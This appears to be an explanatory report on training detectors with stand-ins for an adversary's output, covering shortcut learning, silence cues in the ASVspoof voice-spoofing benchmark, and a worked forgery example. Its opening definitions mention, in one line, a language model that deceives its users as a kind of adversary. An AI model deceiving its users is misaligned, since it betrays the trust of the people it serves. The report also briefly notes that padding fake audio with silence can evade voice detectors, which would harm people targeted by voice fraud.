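# Proxy negative examples: detectors trained on stand-ins for an adversary's output

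## Detectors, adversaries and stand-in negative examples

A detector is a program that examines an item and decides whether to accept it as genuine. The item may be a painting offered as a van Gogh, a press photograph, a student's essay, a voice on the telephone or an answer from a language model. The adversary is whoever or whatever produces the items that the detector must catch in use, such as a forger, a person passing off machine output as their own, or a model that deceives its users. The target property is what the detector has to judge, such as authorship, machine generation or deceit.

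Developers usually find the rule for such a judgement by training a program on examples of both kinds, rather than writing it by hand. Genuine examples are usually easy to get, but forgers and fraudsters rarely share their work. Developers therefore use stand-ins, called proxy negatives, such as other painters' work or fakes they make themselves.

The two collections may then differ in more than the target property. For example, one collection might come from a museum's photographer and the other from auction websites. An incidental feature is a difference between the collections that has nothing to do with the target property. The learning program has no information about which differences its makers care about, so the detector may sort items by how they were collected.

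### How developers train and score a detector

Suppose a bank wants to reject synthetic voices. Its developers gather recordings of real customers (the genuine class) and of synthetic speech, and label each one. A program computes a suspicion score for each recording. At first the scores are unrelated to the labels. The program compares each score with the label, adjusts its weights slightly so that synthetic recordings score higher and real ones lower, and repeats this many thousands of times. The developers then choose a threshold, and the detector rejects any recording that scores above it.

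The synthetic recordings are the negative examples. In this report, "negative" means a training example that stands for what the adversary makes. Some papers call the same class "positive", as a medical test is positive when it finds the disease. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ASVspoof 2021*, a review of a competition for voice detectors, call genuine speech the positive set, which matches the usage here. The names of the errors vary too. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, call it a miss when the detector rejects a genuine recording and a false alarm when it accepts a synthetic one. This report reverses those terms, so the miss rate is the share of the adversary's items that the detector accepts as genuine, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine items that it rejects.

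Moving the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other. A detector that rejects everything, for example, misses nothing but also rejects all genuine input. Speech researchers therefore often report the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. Random scores give an EER of 50 per cent.

Another common measure needs no threshold at all. Draw one negative N and one genuine item G at random, and write s for the suspicion score. The AUC (short for "area under the curve") is the probability that the negative gets the higher score, with ties counting half:

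AUC = P(s(N) > s(G)) + ½ · P(s(N) = s(G))

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A value below 0.5 means that the detector ranks the two classes the wrong way round more often than not, which can happen when an incidental feature is associated with one class in the training data and with the other class elsewhere.

These figures mean little when measured on the training examples, because a detector can memorise them. Developers therefore set aside part of each collection before training and score the detector on that part, which is called a held-out test. This test can expose memorising, but not a rule that relies on a feature of the whole collection, because the held-out items come from the same collection.

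*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates the gap with a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the moons were smaller than the stars, and a shape's position in the frame depended on whether it was a star or a moon. A classifier could therefore do the task equally well by shape, by number of white pixels, or by position. A standard neural network trained on these pictures learned to use position. All three rules would score the same on a held-out test. The pixel-counting rule would fail on new pictures with shapes of random size, and the network's rule would fail on new pictures with shapes in random places. A shortcut is a decision rule like these two, which works on test data collected like the training data but fails on data collected differently.

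### The tanks and the weather

Many people in machine learning first meet the idea through an older story. In the version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, published in 2008, the US Army wanted a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. Researchers had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it classified all the remaining photographs correctly. When the Pentagon tested it on its own photographs, the results were no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny days.

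The held-out test in the story is sound by the usual standard, but it failed because the 100 spare photographs came from the same outings as the 100 used in training.

The story is probably a legend. Gwern, an independent writer, collected dozens of tellings in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no primary source for any of them. In print, the story goes back to a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, and a 1991 BBC series has a similar account. The tellings contradict one another on nearly every detail, including whether the tanks were photographed in sunshine or under clouds and whether they were American, Soviet or plywood. In the version told by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, the photos differed because somebody had developed two rolls of film differently, not because of the weather. Jeff Kaufman's *Detecting Tanks* (2015) notes that Hubert Dreyfus printed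 the story twice in 1992 in almost the same words, but called it a "legend" only once. Kaufman also found it odd that, with so many people working on such projects, nobody had come forward to correct the story.

The story of a failed tank detector seems to draw on two sources from the 1960s. Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall, then at Philco-Ford, built a system that recognised tanks in aerial photographs and published a paper on it in 1964. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Neither the paper nor his recollection mentions a failure, and a related project report describes a processing step that removed absolute brightness from the pictures.

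The other piece is a recollection by Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, who wrote to Yudkowsky in 2013 that the story came from him. About half a century earlier, at a meeting in Los Angeles, he had heard a talk on a network that could detect tanks in a picture. He remarked that the picture with the tanks had obviously been made on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, and suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright from dim. He did not claim that anyone checked. Gwern supposes that the talk was about Kanal and Randall's system and that people who repeated Fredkin's suggestion came to treat it as fact. That is a reasonable guess, though Fredkin named neither the speaker nor the year.

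Gwern also thinks the story exaggerates the danger. Networks trained on large, varied photo collections mostly carry over to new settings, with some loss of accuracy, and modern training methods deliberately vary the brightness of pictures. This objection is fair for general image recognition but weaker for a detector trained on proxy negatives, because the genuine items often all come from one source and the negatives all from another. Any difference between the two sources then correlates with the label.

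The essay reproduces machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich's report of a real case of that alignment. His project photographed insects of 54 classes, preserved in alcohol. Student workers took one box at a time, each holding a single class. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, different ones on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the pixels behind its decisions showed that it was using the bubbles rather than the insects. Dietterich advised always randomising the order, even without knowing what might go wrong.

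### What makes a negative example a proxy

A proxy negative is a negative example that the real adversary did not produce, regardless of its quality. An imitation that an art student paints for a data set is a proxy negative even if it is better than the forgeries that real forgers have tried to sell.

A proxy, as defined here, is not necessarily harmful. Training on it may work well if it resembles the adversary's output in every feature the detector uses and resembles the genuine class in all incidental features. Whether it works has to be measured in each case.

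"Adversary" here means the party that produces the items a detector must catch when it is in use, with the tools and aims that party has at the time. So the same file can be a proxy negative for one detector and real adversary output for another. Proxy negatives come in four kinds.

**Found stand-ins** are items that already existed and that somebody made for another reason. Schaerf (2023), in *Art Authentication with Vision Transformers*, trained detectors for van Gogh's paintings partly on works by painters with closely related styles. None of those painters was forging anything. (The paper itself uses "proxies" for these works only, and counts imitations separately.)

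**Staged attacks** come from people who play the adversary to produce data. *ASVspoof 5* (2024) describes a benchmark for which a group of contributors built text-to-speech systems to produce spoofed speech, which is speech meant to pass for a particular person's. In earlier editions of the series, the organisers verified that such speech, though not made by criminals, could fool a speaker-recognition system.

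**Manufactured fakes** are examples that a developer produces in bulk, without anyone attacking anything, such as images from a generator that the developer labels "fake". Voice researchers have done this with replay attacks, in which the adversary plays a recording of the victim's voice into a microphone. For the 2019 edition of the same benchmark, the organisers computed such replays by simulating rooms and loudspeakers. Liu and colleagues report that detectors generally did worse on replays recorded in real rooms than on these simulated ones. Two years later, four of the ten best systems were close to useless on a newly simulated set, by the organisers' cost measure, while the typical result on real recordings was much better. Simulated attacks can evidently make a detector look better or worse than it is.

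**The adversary's outdated output** is the only kind of stand-in that an adversary made, though not the present adversary. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) mentions a fraud in which a synthetic voice cost a company's chief executive 243,000 dollars. A recording of that call would have been a real negative example for a detector built the same week, but it would be a stand-in for a detector that faces today's voice cloning, because fraudsters have since replaced the tools they used.

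The kinds are not sharply separated. Speech from a synthesiser that a contributor tuned to fool one system is a staged attack, but running the same synthesiser over ten thousand sentences starts to resemble manufacture. An item can also belong to two kinds. The synthetic speech in the 2021 edition of the benchmark came from methods that predate 2020, so it is now both staged and outdated.

### Silence in a voice-spoofing benchmark

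ASVspoof is a series of public competitions, begun in 2015, for programs that distinguish genuine speech from spoofed speech. The data from its 2019 edition became a standard training set. The genuine recordings came from an existing corpus of people reading sentences aloud, and the spoofed ones came from text-to-speech programs and voice conversion, which turns one person's speech into another's voice.

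Müller and colleagues noticed that the genuine recordings began and ended with much longer silences than most of the spoofed ones. The spoofed ones had less silence because builders of text-to-speech programs usually trim it from their training material, so the programs start talking at once. But the length of a pause before the first word is no evidence of a synthetic voice, since anyone can cut or add a second of silence.

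To test how much this pause alone revealed, they trained a small network using only the duration of the silence at the start of each recording. Its EER was 15.1 per cent on the test set and 31.1 per cent on the development set, which contains fewer kinds of attack that can be recognised by their lack of silence.

They then tested full detectors of three designs. On whole recordings, these reached EERs between 5.9 and 8.3 per cent. When the experimenters trimmed the silence, or used random 2.4-second slices that did not reliably include the opening pause, every design had an EER of at least 19 per cent, which is worse than the network that used a single number. The table shows their other comparisons alongside a later one by Elabid and Arar on the same test set.

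| Detector | Where the experimenters removed silence | EER before | EER after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, a recurrent network (Müller and colleagues) | Test recordings only | 7.35% | 35.32% |
| RawNet2, an official baseline (Müller and colleagues) | Training recordings; test recordings unclear | 3.61% | 15.50% |
| Classifier on WavLM, a pretrained speech model (Elabid and Arar) | Test recordings only | 1.48% | 7.75% |
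| The same classifier on WavLM (Elabid and Arar) | Training and test recordings | 1.48% | 5.99% |

The LSTM row is the most striking because only the silent edges were removed, while the detector, the voices and the words stayed the same. The RawNet2 row is weaker evidence because, as Elabid and Arar point out, the 2021 paper does not state whether the test recordings were trimmed too. If they weren't, some of the increase may come from a mismatch between the training and test recordings.

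Another reason not to attribute all of these increases to the length of the silence is that silence in a real recording contains faint room noise and traces of the microphone, which a synthesiser may well fail to imitate. Müller and colleagues accept that a detector may legitimately use this evidence. Trimming the silence removes it along with the incidental feature of length. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) separated the effects of content and length by masking parts of the recordings, and found that the content of the silence matters as well as its share of the recording.

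To examine the problem in the next edition, the organisers included a subset of recordings from which a program had removed everything but speech, without telling the competitors. Liu and colleagues report that the ten best systems did substantially worse on this subset, especially on text-to-speech. The drop was smaller for voice conversion, which keeps the pauses of the original recording. Liu and colleagues concluded that the length of silence is a characteristic of the database and should not serve as a cue, though the sound within the silence may.

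Liu and colleagues also found that detectors did worse on genuine speech from an unfamiliar source. Competitors had trained on the 2019 data only. The best system had an EER of 0.55 per cent when the genuine speech in the test came from the familiar corpus, and 23.39 per cent when it came from a 2018 collection for voice-conversion research. Scores for spoofed speech hardly changed between sources, but genuine speech from the new collection scored more like spoofed speech. The two sets of genuine speech differed so much in their proportion of silence that this proportion alone could separate them with an EER of 11.9 per cent. They suggest, without claiming proof, that the systems had partly learned to recognise genuine speech by its usual proportion of silence.

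Elabid and Arar have since remeasured the original data. The median silence at the start of a test recording is 0.77 seconds for genuine speech and 0.05 seconds for spoofed speech. A simple classifier that used only the silence at both ends had an EER of about 19 or 23 per cent, depending on how quiet a sound must be to count as silence. On In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures gathered from public sources, the same classifier had an EER of between 49 and 58 per cent, which is chance or somewhat worse. The fakes in that collection, which were made for an audience and not for a benchmark, start with a pause (a median of 0.24 seconds), while the genuine clips don't.

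The 2021 paper suggested that detectors might owe most of their success to silence in the recordings, and its figures support this for the designs of that time. The WavLM classifier in the table loses far less performance when the silence is removed, so newer systems still use silence but depend on it much less. Training and testing on trimmed recordings lowered the classifier's error on In-the-Wild by 2.0 to 4.4 points across six versions, although only three of these gains remain clear after accounting for the small number of speakers.

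The benchmark now uses new source material, but the pattern partly remains. *ASASVIcomtech* (2024), a competitor's report on the fifth edition, found that most training recordings start without a pause, and that those that start with one are either genuine or from just two types of attack. In 2026, *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* still used the 2021 subsets without silence to keep detectors from using this shortcut.

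### Neighbouring problems

Proxy negatives differ from mislabelled examples, such as a forgery filed among the authentic works, because their labels are true. A painting by one of van Gogh's contemporaries is correctly labelled as not a van Gogh, so checking labels will never reveal the problem with using it as a stand-in for a forgery.

Class imbalance is a difference in the number of examples in each class. The 2019 training set has 22,800 spoofed recordings and 2,580 genuine ones. Elabid and Arar corrected for this by giving each genuine recording about nine times the weight of a spoofed one, but this did not remove the difference in silence between the two classes. Imbalance does make accuracy very misleading. In the matching test set, 63,882 of 71,237 recordings are spoofed, so a rule that calls everything spoofed is 90 per cent accurate. Müller and colleagues' silence network was only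 85 per cent accurate, but its equal error rate shows that it could distinguish spoofed from genuine recordings better than chance.

A detector lacks robustness when it relies on the right evidence but loses that evidence as the input gets worse, for instance on a bad telephone line. The 2021 organisers sent both genuine and spoofed speech through real telephone networks, and the detectors performed only slightly worse. Because both classes went through the same lines, detectors could not use line noise to tell them apart. If only the spoofed speech had gone through the lines, the noise would have become an incidental feature. Experimenters can measure lack of robustness separately from reliance on incidental features.

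An attacker can also craft inputs to fool a particular model, often through changes too small for a person to notice. This takes effort and some knowledge of the detector. But if the detector learned a shortcut from proxy negatives, a forger may evade it without trying to, or even knowing it exists. An attacker who knows the shortcut can also use it to craft fakes with little effort. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* describes such an attack on voice detectors, which adds silence to the beginning and end of the fake.

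### Two hard cases

A developer might train a forgery detector on authentic paintings photographed for museum catalogues and a forgery photographed by a police laboratory after it was exposed. The forgery is not a proxy negative, because a real forger made it and sold it as authentic. But the laboratory's lighting distinguishes it from every genuine example, and the detector can learn to recognize the lighting. Using real forgeries therefore does not by itself keep incidental differences out of the training set. Conversely, the developer could remove this difference by photographing a student's imitation in the museum with the museum's camera. The imitation would still be a proxy negative, and training on it could still mislead the detector if forgers paint differently from students.

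The other case is a forger who once fooled the experts, has served a sentence and now sells imitations openly under his own name. His new paintings are proxy negatives because the detector has to catch paintings that somebody passes off as authentic, and he no longer makes those. They would not be proxies if "adversary" meant a person. He now has no reason to hunt for old canvas or fake the cracks of age, and he may sign his own name where he once would have copied a signature. His imitations are therefore probably very close proxies for a detector that uses only brushwork, and poorer ones for a detector that also uses the surface and the signature. If a dealer removes the name and offers one of them as authentic, it stops being a proxy and becomes an item the detector must catch, even though the brushwork is unchanged.

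## Why training can reward an incidental difference

The voice detectors that relied on silence were trained correctly. A learning program searches for whatever separates its two collections of examples, and silence separated the two collections of recordings. A short calculation shows that even a perfect learning program with unlimited examples can rely on an incidental feature.

### The ratio behind the best detector

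Let x stand for everything the detector can measure about an item. Write p(x | genuine) for how common those measurements are among genuine items, and p(x | proxy) for how common they are among the proxies. If the training set has equal numbers of both, the genuine share of the training items with measurements x is

q(x) = p(x | genuine) / [p(x | genuine) + p(x | proxy)]

Most detectors learn by minimising a penalty called log loss. If the detector outputs a probability f that an item is genuine, the penalty is −log f when the item is genuine and −log(1 − f) when it isn't. Over all training items with measurements x, the average penalty is −q log f − (1 − q) log(1 − f), which is smallest at f = q. The best detector for the training data therefore outputs q, and it accepts an item when q is above one half. That happens exactly when

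p(x | genuine) / p(x | proxy) > 1

If the classes are unequal in size, or one kind of error matters more than the other, the 1 becomes some other number but the ratio stays the same. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) derives this result for a related task, recognising inputs unlike anything in a program's training data. Researchers working on that task also train on stand-ins, which they call surrogates, because they don't know what inputs the program will receive in use.

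The ratio is also optimal in a stronger sense. By a lemma that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, no rule with the same false-alarm rate has a lower miss rate than a threshold on this ratio. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) adds that the ratio therefore gives the highest possible AUC as well. But these guarantees hold only for the two distributions in the ratio. The developer wants a detector that thresholds a different one:

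p(x | genuine) / p(x | adversary)

The training set has no examples from which to estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) describes this ratio as the right score, but says that the distribution in the denominator is hard to obtain and that practical methods use a proxy instead.

### When the two ratios rank items alike

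Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that two scores have the same AUC on every possible pair of distributions if and only if one is a strictly increasing function of the other, which means they rank all items in the same order. So training on proxies does not worsen the ranking if the training ratio rises whenever the wanted ratio rises.

Identical distributions are sufficient to preserve the ranking, but not necessary. Suppose nine tenths of the negatives are the adversary's own work and one tenth are mislabelled genuine items. If r is the wanted ratio, the training ratio is r / (0.9 + 0.1r), which rises with r. The mislabelled items therefore don't change the ranking, although the developer may have to move the threshold. The ranking also stays the same if the proxies and the adversary's items both differ from genuine ones in a single feature and in the same direction. For example, if forgers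 paint with slightly hesitant strokes and art students with very hesitant ones, a detector that learned hesitation from the students can also rank the forgers' work correctly.

The order breaks when some feature is strong evidence against the proxies and weak evidence, or none, against the adversary.

A developer can't avoid the issue by leaving out negatives and scoring each item by how common its measurements are among genuine ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that this score ranks items in the same order as an ideal detector trained against uniform noise. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that the score is optimal if the unwanted items are spread uniformly over the space of measurements. Forgeries are not, so uniform noise is also a proxy here, and it bears little resemblance to photographs of forged paintings.

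### A worked example with lighting and brushwork

Suppose a museum wants to detect forgeries of one painter's work. It trains a detector on its own studio's photographs of genuine works and, as proxies for forgeries, photographs of other painters' works from auction websites. The studio also photographs any painting offered to the museum, so real forgeries appear in the same lighting as the genuine works. The detector measures only the lighting and whether the brushwork matches the painter's.

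| Feature | Genuine works | Proxies | Real forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum lighting | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Matching brushwork | 90% | 30% | 60% |

If the two features are independent within each class and the classes are equal in size, the ratio for a painting is the product of one factor for lighting and one for brushwork. Against the proxies, museum lighting multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and other lighting divides it by 19. Matching brushwork multiplies it by 0.90/0.30 = 3, and brushwork that doesn't match divides it by 0.70/0.10 = 7. Against real forgeries, the lighting factor is 1 because lighting has the same distribution in both classes.

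| Painting | Genuine / proxy | Genuine / forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Museum lighting, matching brushwork | 57 | 1.5 |
| Museum lighting, other brushwork | 2.7 | 0.25 |
| Other lighting, matching brushwork | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| Other lighting, other brushwork | 0.0075 | 0.25 |

The best detector for the training data accepts the top two rows and rejects the bottom two. It depends on lighting alone, since a factor of 3 or 7 can't outweigh a factor of 19. It correctly classifies 95 per cent of genuine works and 95 per cent of proxies, so it scores 95 per cent on the held-out test, but it catches only 5 per cent of forgeries.

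A rule that used only brushwork would accept 90 per cent of genuine works and reject 70 per cent of proxies, for a held-out score of 80 per cent. It would catch 40 per cent of forgeries, eight times as many as the lighting rule. A developer who compared the two rules on held-out data would still choose the lighting rule.

Now suppose the museum has the proxies photographed again in its own studio, so that 95 per cent of them are in museum lighting too. Negatives that match the genuine class in this way are called aligned negatives, and a later section explains how to make them. Both lighting factors become 1, and training produces the brushwork rule. The held-out score falls from 95 to 80 per cent, while the share of forgeries caught rises from 5 to 40 per cent.

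The first detector's scores are somewhat more useful than its verdicts, because they still rank museum-lit paintings with matching brushwork above museum-lit paintings without it. Its AUC is 0.98 against the proxies and 0.64 against real forgeries, where the best possible detector with these two features would reach only 0.65. If the museum raised the threshold and accepted only the top row of the table, the detector would catch 43 per cent of forgeries and reject 14.5 per cent of genuine works. But the training data give the museum no reason to do this, because the change lowers the held-out score from 95 to 92 per cent.

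### Two failures that look the same

Even after the museum has equalised the lighting, the detector misses 60 per cent of forgeries, because forgers in this example match the painter's brushwork that often. A detector trained on any number of real forgeries would use the same brushwork rule and miss the same 60 per cent, so the proxies are not the cause. The two ratios now rank all four kinds of painting in the same order, so the detector's ranking is right, but brushwork is weak evidence of whether a painting is forged.

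A detector may miss a forgery because it learned an incidental feature, as the lighting detector did, or because it learned a relevant feature that the adversary can imitate, as the brushwork detector did. Better training examples can fix the reliance on lighting, but the museum needs other evidence, such as a chemical analysis of the paint, if the adversary imitates brushwork well.

A museum could tell the two detectors apart by rephotographing a missed forgery in ordinary light. Only the lighting detector would then reject it.

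The silence in the voice recordings had an incidental feature, its length, and a relevant one, the faint room noise within it. Builders of synthesisers can learn to imitate that noise well, and a detector that relied on it would then fail without any fault in its training set. The ratio describes only the two collections, so it can't distinguish incidental features from relevant ones. That distinction depends on what the developer wants the detector to judge.

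Proxies can still make a feature that forgers can imitate look stronger than it is. The brushwork rule misses 30 per cent of proxies and 60 per cent of forgeries, so the held-out test, which uses proxies, understates its miss rate by half. Even so, the rule is the right one for the evidence available.

### How far the miss rate can move

There is an exact limit to how much a miss rate can change between proxies and the adversary. The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one set of items:

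TV(P, Q) = max over all sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

A fixed detector accepts some set of items, A. Its miss rate on proxies is the probability that a proxy falls in A, and its miss rate on the adversary is the probability that one of the adversary's items does. As A is among the sets in the definition,

|miss rate on adversary − miss rate on proxies| ≤ TV(proxy, adversary)

If every possible group of items differs in frequency by at most ten percentage points between the proxies and the adversary's items, then every detector's miss rate also differs by at most ten points between them. In the painting example the distance is 0.90, and the lighting rule's miss rates differ by that full amount, with 5 per cent on proxies and 95 per cent on forgeries. With equal lighting the distance falls to 0.30, and the brushwork rule's miss rates of 30 and 60 per cent again differ by the full distance.

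Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a more general bound for a classifier trained on one kind of data and used on another. Their bound has an extra term for cases where the correct labels change, and their measure of distance is twice the one used here. They also explain that total variation cannot be estimated accurately from a finite sample if the distributions may have any shape, and that it is stricter than necessary because it covers every possible set of items, including sets that no real detector would pick out.

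Their remedy is to count only the sets that a given family of classifiers can pick out. A developer can estimate this smaller distance by training a classifier from that family to tell the two samples apart. The better it does, the greater the distance. In the museum's case, a classifier could separate the original proxies from real forgeries with 95 per cent accuracy, which would be a clear warning. But a developer without a sample of real forgeries can't estimate either distance.

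A single distance also hides how much the outcome depends on the rule. Siry, Webster and colleagues (2020), in *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity*, describe the Lorenz diagram, which shows for every possible rule the share of one distribution that it accepts alongside the share of the other. With the original proxies, a rule that misses 5 per cent of proxies could miss anything between 0.15 and 95 per cent of forgeries. (A rule at the low end would reject almost all genuine works too.)

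The bound also assumes that the adversary stays the same. If forgers learn what the detector measures and change their work, the distance changes too.

### Why a high held-out score is not evidence about the adversary

The calculations above support a more general argument, which needs no numbers:

1. The negatives in a held-out test come from the same collection as the negatives in training, so they are proxies.
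2. The held-out score depends only on the detector, the genuine collection and the proxy collection.
3. Replacing one adversary with another changes none of these.
4. An observation that would be the same whether a claim is true or false is no evidence for it.
5. So a high held-out score is no evidence that the detector catches the adversary's items.

Suppose two museums have identical training sets and therefore identical detectors, and both measure a held-out score of 95 per cent. One museum photographs every offered painting in its studio, and its detector catches 5 per cent of forgeries. The other accepts photographs from sellers, only 5 per cent of which have museum-like lighting, and its detector catches 95 per cent of forgeries.

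The third premise is the questionable one. A change of forger wouldn't alter a finished data set, but developers seldom choose proxies at random and often have some reason to think that theirs resemble the adversary's output. If a developer knows that the total variation distance between the two is at most 0.1, a held-out miss rate of 5 per cent implies a real miss rate of 15 per cent or less. The score is then evidence only when combined with a belief about resemblance, which the score itself doesn't support. The conclusion should therefore be that the score is no evidence *on its own*.

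A held-out score is better evidence about false alarms, because the developer's genuine examples usually come from the genuine class. It can still be unreliable when the source of genuine examples changes, as happened when the voice detectors were given genuine speech from an unfamiliar corpus.

The argument also applies outside forgery. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) discuss chest X-rays that show pacemakers. Pacemakers are a common treatment for heart disease, so a classifier can look for them instead of the disease itself. It then gets a misleadingly high score on validation images that also contain pacemakers. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), D'Amour and colleagues showed in 2022 that models that perform equally well in training often behave differently in deployment, across many areas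 of machine learning.

### Do networks take the shortcut that is available?

This reasoning describes an ideal learner. The mathematics shows that a shortcut is available and scores well, but not that a real network, with finite data and a particular training method, will use it. Bitterwolf and colleagues make the same reservation about their own results, which hold only in the limit of unlimited data. They note that real methods may have built-in preferences, which would have to be identified by experiment.

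Robert Geirhos and colleagues named shortcut learning in 2020, in the paper with the stars and moons task. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tested how strongly networks prefer simple features. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes. In their simplest feature, one class had high values and the other low ones, so one piece was enough. In the complex features, the two classes alternated in bands, so the boundary needed several pieces.

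When every feature predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the simplest one. Shah and colleagues checked this by shuffling one set of features across the test examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones had no effect, even with 249 complex features and one simple one. Shah and colleagues also made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks classified these by the digit, and shuffling the photographs had no effect. Yet one of the four could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when it had only the photographs.

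In a more surprising experiment, the networks' preference for the simple feature lowered their accuracy on ordinary test data. The simple feature was now only 95 per cent predictive, while each complex feature was 100 per cent predictive. The networks still relied on the simple one and scored about 95 per cent. When the experimenters removed it, the same networks learned the complex features and scored 100 per cent.

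These data sets are artificial, and *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that the usual measures of the preference all rely on carefully controlled data. Some evidence comes from more natural images. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, found that models trained on two real image collections depended on only a small part of the variation in their inputs. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks trained on texture tasks learned from a few low-frequency components (broad, gradual changes across the picture), although the many high-frequency components (fine detail) predicted the label better. Its explanation is that each training step strengthens the simple feature, which soon accounts for most examples and leaves little error from which to learn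 the others.

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) traces the preference for simple features largely to the activation function, the formula that each unit of a network applies to its input. The experiments used collages of a digit and a photograph, both of which predicted the label. A network with the standard formula relied on the digit and did no better than chance on tests where only the photograph was informative. With a formula optimised for the photographs, the same kind of network relied on them much more, but after enough further training it went back to relying mainly on the digits. The search for that formula also used validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label. For a forgery detector, the equivalent would be a set of examples in which lighting doesn't separate the classes, and a developer who had such a set could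 simply train on it.

The objection is therefore right in principle, but the experiments mostly count against it. Networks tend to learn simple features, whether or not they are incidental, so a shortcut that is hard to compute may go unused. But overall lighting and the length of a pause are among the simplest features. A real network may even do worse than the ideal detector in the painting example. The ideal score had an AUC of 0.64 against forgeries because it retained some information about brushwork. A network that used only lighting would have an AUC of 0.5.

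### Would more data fix it?

More examples from the same two sources help the detector estimate more accurately how much more common an item's features are among genuine items than among proxies. If lighting best separates the two sources, the added examples train the detector to classify by lighting more consistently.

It would be too quick to say that more data never helps. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a rule p, leaving out a part that is the same for all rules, is

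cost(p) = L(p) + N · D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples and D(p) is the average number of bits per example that the rule wastes through poor predictions. Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits and wastes 0.5 bits per example, while a shape rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The colour rule is cheaper up to 2,250 examples, and the shape rule is cheaper beyond that.

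Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. In one version, the digit's colour was a simpler but less reliable clue than its shape. Networks with little data relied on colour, and networks with more data switched to shape. In the other version, each image had a small watermark. The watermarks were very informative but numerous and hard to learn, and extra data moved the networks away from shape and towards the watermarks. The theory predicted quite accurately how much data the networks needed to switch, with a correlation of 0.976 between predicted and observed values. The researchers point out that features in real data are seldom as neatly separate as the ones they used.

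So more data helps when the incidental feature is simpler than the relevant one but predicts the training labels less well, and does harm when the incidental feature is complex but predicts them better. In the painting example, lighting is presumably simpler than brushwork and certainly predicts the labels better, so training never favors the brushwork rule, however large N becomes. But if the museum adds proxies that other museums photographed, the ratio changes and lighting predicts the labels less well.

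### Would larger models fix it?

A larger network can represent more complicated rules. That helps only if the training data rewards one of them.

In Shah and colleagues' experiment with the 95 per cent feature, networks with 300 units in each layer did no better than networks with 100, and a search over training settings didn't help either. Teney and colleagues report that a network's width affects how much it can represent but not which functions it is biased towards. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites recent work in which larger networks are often biased towards simple solutions despite their capacity.

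The best evidence on the other side comes from Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to tell whether the sum of a list of five whole numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only the largest number, and they varied how often this gave the right answer in training. They tested each network on 2,048 lists where the shortcut was always wrong, and counted a run as a success if the network got them all right at some point in training.

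| Shortcut correct in training | Smallest model (one layer) | Largest model (two layers) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of examples | 10 of 30 runs | 0 of 30 runs |
| 70% of examples | 2 of 30 runs | 13 of 30 runs |
| 90% of examples | 0 of 30 runs | 23 of 30 runs |

As the shortcut became more reliable, the smallest model got stuck on it, while the largest found the true rule more often. Chou and Hoang suggest that once a network has learned the shortcut, the examples that fit it produce almost no error, so the exceptions dominate the rest of training. They suggest that a network with enough capacity can then reorganise around the true rule. They present this as a hypothesis that fits their measurements, since they haven't yet intervened on the mechanism directly. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs found the true rule at the 90 per cent setting, but 15 of those later lost it.

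The result shows that capacity can matter, but the true rule in this task was right about every training example, including the exceptions, so a network that learned it had a lower error. In the museum's training set, the brushwork rule makes four times as many errors as the lighting rule. Training would therefore still favor lighting in a larger network, which would only estimate the wrong ratio more precisely.

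Large models pretrained on other data may still do better in practice. Marty and colleagues argue that pretraining makes complex rules easier to learn, which would fit with the WavLM voice classifier relying less on silence.

### Is a harder proxy always safe?

Easy proxies can let a detector succeed by a trick, so there is some reason to look for proxies that are harder to tell from genuine items. Uniform noise is the easiest proxy, and Bitterwolf and colleagues observe that a program able to tell photographs from noise has learned little about other photographs.

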